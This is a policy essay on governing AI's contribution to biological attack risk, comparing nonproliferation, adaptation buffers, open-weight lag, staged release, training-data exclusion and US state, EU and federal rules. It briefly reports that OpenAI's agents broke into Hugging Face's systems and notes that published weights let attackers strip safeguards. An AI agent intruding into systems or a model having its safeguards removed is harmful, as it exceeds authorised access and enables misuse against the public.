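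The difference also limits the comparison with nuclear weapons. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Nuclear inspectors haven't faced this problem, because real bombs still need kilograms of material. But an AI system that needed a world-class computing cluster, she writes, can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

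### The case for keeping dangerous models out of reach

The best-known plan for nonproliferation comes from an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep weaponisable AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their plan has three parts:

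- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need licences that name each chip's recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and switch themselves off in the wrong country.
- **Information security** means protecting model weights from theft and leaks. It also includes an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists.
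- **AI security** means safeguards on the models that the public can use. Companies would filter dangerous requests, but could give verified researchers fuller access. Governments would test the safeguards.

The plan is less heavy-handed than this list might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing could keep up with AI, and suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the harm when someone misuses their models. They expect companies to keep secrets from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who believe everyone should have the model weights, but not from a superpower.

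Chips have two of the advantages that made uranium controllable, since they are physical and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. But that correlation applies to training a capable model, and a terrorist only needs to run one. Toner writes that export controls can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, though they could limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model. Compute security is therefore well suited to controlling who builds frontier models, but much less suited to preventing the terrorism that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about.

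A ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills would directly target the dangerous ability, but it would be hard to define. The latest hosted models already score about as well as teams of top virologists on one written test, while the only large laboratory trial found that 2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. The ban might therefore apply now if it were based on the written test, but might not apply for years if it were based on laboratory results.

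It would also need China's agreement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that a Beijing company's model was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rival powers have cooperated before, because no government wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but far more companies can train a capable model than can enrich uranium, and a single defector could release one to everyone.

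### Why permanent denial would probably fail

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation, including that a single attack could kill millions and that society can't yet reliably prevent one, but she objects to trying to deny access forever. As the ability became cheaper, the rules would have to cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually private individuals. Such a regime would be "ineffective and freedom-damaging".

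In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar escalation. A government serious about denying access would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to hosted ones, and would need continuing authority over what companies could release. They also call the strategy brittle, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it.

The plan's several layers back each other up against a customer of a hosted model, but publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would get past all of them. Attackers wouldn't need a large stock of chips or have to steal the weights, and they could remove the safeguards. DNA screening and air filters would still work after publication.

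Brittleness is a good reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but a weak reason not to use it for a while. Even a delay that is certain to end can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, and she favours some delay herself. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their Knight Institute essay that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

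### Making use of the delay

This is the idea behind Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a foreseeable dangerous ability becomes widely available. She isn't a biosecurity expert, but the measures she sketches for using that time, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, closely match what biosecurity experts recommend.

Bernardi and colleagues provide a wider framework, which divides the path from a new AI ability to serious harm into five steps. Their own examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI, but the framework works for a biological attack too:

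| Step | Type of intervention | Example for a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody develops the ability | Change what developers build | Leave hazardous data out of training |
| The ability spreads | Control who gets it | Give it to vetted users first |
| Somebody tries to misuse it | Avoidance | Screen DNA orders, and punish attempts |
| The attempt does its first harm | Defence | Respirators and clean indoor air |
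| The harm grows | Remedy | Treatment and vaccines |

AI-specific rules mostly act in the first two rows, and they lose force as capable models spread. The measures in the last three rows take as given which abilities exist and who has them, so they keep working. Bernardi and colleagues compare these measures to adaptation to climate change, which on one estimate receives 27 per cent of climate funding, with the rest going to prevention. They think efforts against the dangers of advanced AI have neglected adaptation.

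### Four months against eleven

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how long the defences take to build. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The new American policy on DNA screening was issued on 5 November 2026 and won't take full effect until October 2027, about eleven months later.

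The months during which people are exposed are roughly:

exposure = time to build the defence − warning − lag

Warning here means the time from the start of work on the defence to the first model with the dangerous ability. Suppose a closed model had first shown a dangerous ability on the day the policy came out, so there was no warning. An open model with the same ability would follow in early March 2027, seven months before the full screening rules. To avoid any exposure, the government would have had to issue the policy seven months before the ability appeared.

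Epoch AI's estimate of four months is probably low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

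Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, but only for cyber capabilities. The British government's testers also measured those, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The last column below subtracts each lag from the eleven months:

| Source | Ability | Lag | Exposure without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | 7 months (5) |
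| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |

All of these lags are shorter than eleven months. The two cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI used its own tests throughout and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was between six and ten months.

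The sum leaves out some factors that would lengthen the exposure and others that would shorten it. The eleven months run only from when the White House issued the policy to when it takes full effect. The White House issued it fifteen months after its own deadline, so the defence will have taken about 26 months from that deadline. But some of the requirements take effect before October, and an attacker needs time to prepare after a model appears. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes getting a model from being able to use it effectively. If an attack took six months of laboratory work, most of the seven exposed months would be over before the attacker was ready, although he would need his DNA earlier.

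Rules on AI also become less effective in stages. When an open model first appears, many people will use it through a company that hosts it, and a government could require that company to watch for misuse. Sites that distribute models can remove dangerous ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual attackers. But people who have already downloaded a copy keep it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took a year or less to match frontier models. After that, monitoring at hosting companies would miss anyone careful enough to run the model at home.

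### What the general lag doesn't show about biology

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks and doesn't measure how much a model helps somebody make a pathogen. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter, and there is some evidence that it has been shorter on written tests.

In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But on Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b was more than six points behind o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. That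 difference is most of the average gap Epoch measured in 2026.

The test may partly explain the near-tie. The best models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts, and a test can't separate models well once they can answer most of its questions. It was also a written test, and written scores have been a poor guide to what novices achieve in the laboratory. No public laboratory trial seems to have compared open and closed models directly.

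Open and closed models also differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the best-scoring open model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model of any kind refused almost all of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. So when an open model matches closed models in ability, an attacker may gain more than the ability scores suggest, because he also faces fewer refusals.

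Many biological design tools become widely available with no lag, because researchers publish the weights from the start. A buffer that depends on companies keeping their best models closed gives no protection against misuse of these tools.

### Earlier warning

A month of warning reduces exposure as much as a month of lag does, and it doesn't require withholding anything from anyone. Toner wants better forecasts of specific dangerous abilities and welcomes the uplift trials that AI companies have begun. Rules that make developers test their models and disclose the results would also help, even if nobody could stop the models from spreading. The people who run screening programmes and vaccine stockpiles would then know what to expect.

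However, good evidence may arrive too late. About eight months passed between the start of the Active Site trial and the publication of its results, by which time open models had probably caught up with the ones it tested. Governments would have to act on quicker, less reliable tests and accept some false alarms. Toner may have raised one herself. In April 2025 she judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. That summer's trial found no clear benefit from models of about that generation. But a government that had believed her and immediately started on DNA screening would have lost very little, because screening is worth having anyway, and it would have been nineteen months ahead of the policy the White House eventually issued.

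Delaying the release of a useful model over a false alarm does more harm than starting on a defence that turns out to be unnecessary, so it makes sense to require less evidence for the defence than for the delay.

### Staged release

In a staged release, trusted defenders get a model before the public does. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, to vetted partners in biodefence. According to Commey, this helps only if the partners put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to everyone.

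If adversaries find a substitute at a constant average rate *λ* and defenders finish at a constant average rate *μ*, the chance that defenders finish first, within a head start of *τ* years, is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is *λ* = 0.95 a year, which means they take just over a year on average. He chose the figure to explore the model and didn't measure it. With that rate:

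| Average time to put the protection in place | Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 4 months | 26% |
| 11 months | 12 months | 47% |
| 11 months | Unlimited | 53% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 65% |

Tripling the head start helps less than building the defence faster. Even an unlimited head start gives slow defenders only about an even chance, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes. In an example of the same race from computer security, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the fixes.

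Limited access may also make biological models harder to govern, because outsiders would know less about what the models can do (NTI, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, 2026). Governments could reduce this problem by giving independent testers access at the same time as the first defenders.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material. Filters and account checks no longer apply once somebody downloads the weights, but every copy still lacks whatever the original model never learned. This is the only way to lengthen the buffer that still has an effect on an open model after its release.

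The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained small language models on data with some hazardous biology text removed. The models resisted substantial later training on such text, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use hazardous information that a user supplied, so the method protects best when an attacker doesn't already know what to look for.

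The results look weaker for biological design tools, whose developers have sometimes left out the genetic data of dangerous viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built tests of how robust such exclusions are. They concluded that current practice may not be particularly effective, because models can in some cases regain what their developers left out. Regaining it takes skill, so exclusion probably does more to stop beginners than experts.

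Excluding hazardous data from training can also hurt defenders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the same models that raise concerns also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance, and that suppressing their abilities indiscriminately gives up some of that protection. A developer could leave hazardous data out of the open version of a model and keep it in a hosted version for verified scientists. Even then, the exclusion would limit misuse only until another developer published a model trained with the hazardous data.

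### When delay stops being worth its cost

A delay that nobody uses to prepare a defence postpones the danger without reducing it. Suppose again that a defence takes eleven months to build and that a rule holds back an open model for four. If the government starts building it immediately, people are exposed for seven months instead of eleven. If it starts only when the model comes out, they are still exposed for eleven months, beginning four months later than they would have been without the rule.

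Righetti's central estimates imply about 1,000 extra expected deaths a month in his scenario of AI-assisted attacks. If the defence removed all of that risk, which is optimistic, cutting exposure by four months would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so each month of well-used delay would be worth up to $13 billion, or up to $130 million if Righetti's figure is a hundred times too high. Even at the lower value, holding back one unusually capable model for a few months might be justified, but it would be much harder to justify holding back every open model, because so many businesses, scientists and defenders rely on them.

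The value of delaying the release of a model's weights also depends on who can find a substitute in the meantime. Commey observes that a state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities through paid access or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. At his baseline rates, 61 per cent of sophisticated adversaries would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50 per cent of defenders, so restriction would delay the defenders more. But casual attackers have hardly any substitutes, so keeping the weights closed denies them almost the whole benefit. The "disturbed loner" whom Amodei fears is in this group, which makes delay more useful against him than against a hostile state.

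Supporters of open models have a real example of this drawback. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The site's head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points matter less in biology, because air filters and respirators don't depend on having the latest model, although vaccine research may.

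Delaying the release of models therefore stops being worthwhile in any of four cases. The defences that the delay was meant to allow time for may be working, so little risk remains to postpone. An equally capable model may already be available to download, so withholding another prevents almost no misuse. The government may have stopped building the defences, so each extra month only postpones the danger. Or the restriction may be hindering vaccine researchers and security staff more than attackers. A rule that delays releases could expire on a set date unless officials show that none of these has happened.

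## How strict a rule on AI does the evidence justify?

A small chance of a terrible attack can justify a strict rule on AI, but only if the rule would help prevent the attack and nothing milder would work as well. In a Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs of an extraordinary measure: it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. These signs are one starting point for comparing the rules that governments have adopted or proposed. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a measure can be extraordinary without all three, but that each one raises the standard of justification. The existence of a less restrictive alternative also raises it.

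Almost any rule on AI developers shows the first two signs to some degree, because no biological weapon made with AI's help is publicly known to have killed anyone, and the developer isn't the person who would release one. The signs therefore barely distinguish a duty to publish test results from a ban on open-weight models. It is more useful to ask what must be true for each rule to be worth having, and what people lose if it isn't.

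### Promises that companies can withdraw

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The June executive order on early government access to frontier models is voluntary too. The president issued it alone, which is the third sign, but a company that objects can decline. When the order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale.

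Voluntary commitments would be worth having even if AI gave attackers very little help, because companies could drop them once they were clearly pointless. But if the danger is real, a company with a less careful competitor can also drop them, and legislators may have put off a law because the commitments seemed to have dealt with the problem.

### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are binding laws passed by state legislatures, and they share a definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. If the incident involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the model must have provided "expert-level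 assistance" in creating or releasing it. New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly) use the same casualty threshold and the same wording on weapons.

An earlier draft of the Californian law set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than more than 50, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Either threshold would exclude the 2001 anthrax letters, which had 22 victims. The Tokyo sarin attack killed 14 people, so it would exceed the lower threshold if at least 37 of the thousands of injuries were serious. The choice between 50 and 100 hardly matters for a germ that spreads from person to person.

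The laws put most of their duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. When it releases a frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the results, and state how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The main differences are in how the states check and punish:

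| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the engrossed bill |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

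Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. To guard against lenient auditors, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that one chamber sends to the other) barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also barred the developer from making payment depend on the result, though the developer would still choose the auditor.

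None of the three laws requires officials to approve a model. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs, but the statement lists the company's owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a test of the model.

The weakness of these laws is that companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop its classifiers. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and half the $2 million a year that each competitor in the earlier illustration gained by dropping its safeguards.

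Disclosure is worthwhile only if developers know things about the danger that outsiders need and wouldn't otherwise learn. They very probably do, even if AI gives attackers little extra help. If AI turns out to add almost nothing to the risk, the loss is mostly paperwork. If compliance costs a company $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties and a tiny fraction for the biggest. Published safety plans might conceivably help an attacker, but the laws let companies redact details to protect public safety.

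### How the laws treat public information

Under the Californian and New York laws and the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer isn't responsible for information from its model if people can get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks). This exclusion addresses a long-standing complaint from generalists. It comes close to writing marginal risk into law, because it compares the model with a library or a search engine.

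The exclusion covers information, though, and a chatbot can also coach. A textbook may contain every fact in a model's answer without telling a beginner which one explains why an experiment failed. A court would have to decide whether a diagnosis of that failure has a "substantially similar form" to a textbook chapter on common errors. If the court decides it doesn't, the exclusion protects a model that recites published facts but not one that troubleshoots. That distinction would fit what the uplift studies suggest about where AI might help.

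The baseline also leaves out other AI models, so a developer can't cite a downloadable model that gives attackers the same help as proof that its own adds no risk. This makes the baseline a wrong measure of the risk added by one more release, which may be close to zero. It is still sensible for a disclosure rule, because otherwise every company could point to the others and nobody would have to report anything. But legislators shouldn't use it for a power to block releases, because officials could then hold back a model that was no more dangerous than several already in circulation.

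"Expert-level assistance" has a similar problem. Written tests and laboratory trials have produced very different results on how much AI helps, and the statutes don't specify which kind of result counts. This ambiguity adds a few paragraphs to a company's report under a disclosure law, but it could determine whether a product goes on sale under a stricter one.

### Supervision in the European Union

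The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to bypass their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not set a casualty threshold, but its preamble lists making chemical and biological weapons easier to develop as an example of a systemic risk.

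The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the European system has a blocking power in reserve. The third sign is absent because an elected parliament and the national governments adopted the Act.

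Supervision requires a stronger assumption than disclosure does, namely that officials can tell good precautions from bad ones even though researchers disagree about which tests predict real danger. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine would be $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European fine is large enough to change companies' behaviour. If officials understand the risk, companies will keep safeguards that competition might otherwise erode. If they don't, companies may refuse honest biologists' questions or delay European launches to avoid a penalty, with little gain in public safety.

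### Treating AI models like aeroplanes

Amodei wants the American government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The government could block or reverse the model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of four specified areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

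Aviation is a good precedent for requiring tests before a product can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, but test results are less trustworthy for AI models than for aircraft. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and they know what loads it will meet in the air. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would help a beginner make a virus. Unlike an aircraft, a model that passes its tests may also face users who spend months looking for a way to misuse it. Regulators can ground an aircraft after a crash, but a power to reverse a model's release works only if the model is hosted.

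How likely must an attack be before blocking a model is worthwhile? If *p* is the chance that blocking would prevent an attack, *D* the harm from the attack and *C* the cost of blocking, then officials should block when

*p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose keeping a model off the market for some months costs $100 million. At $13 million per death, an attack that kills 50 people does $650 million of harm, so the delay would be justified only if *p* exceeded about 15 per cent. For an attack that kills a million people, one chance in 130,000 would be enough, and no test can measure a chance that small. Officials could block nearly any model if the law required only that a huge disaster be conceivable, but they could hardly ever act if it required proof that an attack was being prepared.

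Anthropic's draft bill tries to avoid both extremes by requiring officials to show a judge a foreseeable, near-term risk. This is more careful than the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, that bill uses the same threshold of 50 people. Congress would have voted for the power, but the Commerce Secretary alone would decide each time whether to use it, which the third sign warns about.

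Kapoor and Narayanan worry about government control over AI companies, and cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an example. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his proposal. A court hearing is slower than an emergency order but much harder for an administration to use against a company it dislikes. A law could allow a suspension of a week or two in an emergency and require a court's approval for anything longer.

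A power to block AI models is proportionate only if some models would help attackers much more than what they can already get, tests can identify those models, and holding them back does some good before others publish equivalents. In biology, the evidence for the first two conditions is weak. If either is false, blocking a model deprives the public of the benefits of a harmless model, which may include medical research.

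Rules against whole classes of model, such as a ban on open weights, need still more evidence. They are worthwhile only if milder rules have failed and either nearly every model in the class is dangerous or nobody can pick out the dangerous ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict rules where they would stop, for instance whether they would require approval of every new release or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. Amodei's list answers part of this question, but he also expects that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps fairly soon.

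### The case for waiting

Much of the best case against early regulation comes from Amodei's own account of why he didn't support binding tests sooner. He argues that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs well, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects until those effects have become hard to manage. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have required a lot of pointless work and missed the main risks.

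Amodei writes that this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he says, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list. The figure is illustrative, but chemical schedules and lists of dangerous DNA sequences have a similar problem, and a company can correct its own list much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. For this reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on catastrophic risks.

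Uplift research shows how a legislature might make such a mistake by fixing a conclusion in law while the evidence is still changing. A legislature relying on written tests in 2025 might have concluded that beginners could already do an expert's laboratory work, while one relying on the first laboratory trial might have concluded that no rule was necessary.

Waiting is also risky, because legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a fairly light law, in June 2025. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect in January 2027, about eighteen months after the vote. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on most estimates, so legislators who waited for a clear demonstration of a dangerous ability before starting would probably finish long after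 it had become widely available.

Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the goal into law and leaving the method for later. The FRONTIER Act would do this with licensed private verifiers, who would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and write the more detailed rules, three of them on a 180-day timetable, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

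This answers the objection about outdated standards, but someone still has to make the hard decision about how much risk mitigation is enough. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have verifiers judge whether a company's practices achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, and the companies being assessed will have strong views on what is acceptable.

### Why Amodei stopped waiting

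Amodei chose transparency in 2025 partly because he hoped the evidence it produced would later help legislators aim stricter rules at the worst risks. By June 2026 he thought it was time for those stricter rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, which he said "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In his view it proved that AI models are now tools of national strategic importance, and he wrote that the risks "are clearly here".

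That is a fair conclusion for cyberattacks. It is much less secure for attacks that kill many people, because Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". Mythos shows that a model can acquire a dangerous ability before governments have a law ready, which is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot can make a virus. Amodei also has a commercial interest in how the government regulates his competitors, though his proposal would bind Anthropic too.

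His evidence therefore supports compulsory testing for biological risks better than it supports blocking a model because of them. Officials would learn from testing whether the danger has arrived, and if it hasn't, the tests will have taken only a few weeks and some money. Congress could still create the blocking power now and forbid its use until test results meet a stated standard, such as evidence that a model clearly helps novices with laboratory work in ways no available model already does. A power that officials can't yet use has little downside, and creating it now would save the eighteen months that a new law might take.

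### Compute, company size or measured ability?

Each of these rules must specify which models it covers. The three state laws start with training compute and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is easy to plan for because developers know before training roughly how much compute they will use. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

But a fixed compute threshold will miss more dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that developers need only a third as many each year. After one year it would take about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold, and after three years about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European one. New models would pose the same danger, but the law would no longer apply to them. California's legislature anticipated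 this and required a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, although the department can't make the changes itself. The legislature also acknowledged, in AGORA's text of the law, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

Limiting a rule to large companies protects start-ups from heavy compliance costs. New York's act originally covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version adopted California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The original maximum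 for a first violation was $10 million.

However, revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it sold anything. Under the Californian law, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk.

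Biological design tools escape for two separate reasons. One is the amount of computing they use. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model that researchers used in designing working bacteriophages, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

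6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. The other reason is that all three states define a foundation model as one with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside that definition, however much computing its developers used. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and academics build many of these tools.

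President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it about twentyfold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold would cover more tools without showing which ones are dangerous. For biological tools, the content of the training data is probably a better trigger than the amount of computing, because a small model trained on viruses that infect people may deserve more attention than a large one trained on bacteria.

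Measured ability is the most direct trigger, since it is what people fear. But measuring it requires testing the model, and a developer that would face restrictions after a bad result has a reason to test badly. It makes sense to use rough, easily checked triggers to decide who must test, and to use the results to decide what else the developer must do. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold would then have to test it but could still release it. Anthropic's proposal would also work this way for general-purpose models, though it would leave most biological tools untested.

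### Federal law and the states

US federal policy on state AI laws is changing quickly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House helped to defeat a Utah Republican's disclosure bill, which used the same compute threshold as California's. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

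The third sign is usually applied to new restrictions, but it also fits these efforts to remove them. Elected legislatures passed the state laws, and the president tried to weaken them by executive action. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Congress does have that authority, so a federal statute replacing the state laws would not raise this objection.

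The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. OpenAI has suggested a federal law that codifies recent and pending state laws, an approach that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as "reverse federalism".

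The technology industry argues that AI needs a single national rule because companies can't easily follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that inconsistent rules could impose particularly heavy costs on small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate relies on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The industry's argument has little force against the state laws on catastrophic risk, because they exempt small businesses from the main duties and share most of their definitions, and New York rewrote its law to match California's.

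Freezing state laws for several years would be risky while nobody knows how much AI helps attackers. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, objects to a proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that problem, but it would need a rule for deciding which law is stricter. If Congress required incident reports within 48 hours but no audits, Illinois's law would be weaker on reporting and stronger on audits. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would let Illinois keep its audits while its companies met the shorter federal deadline.
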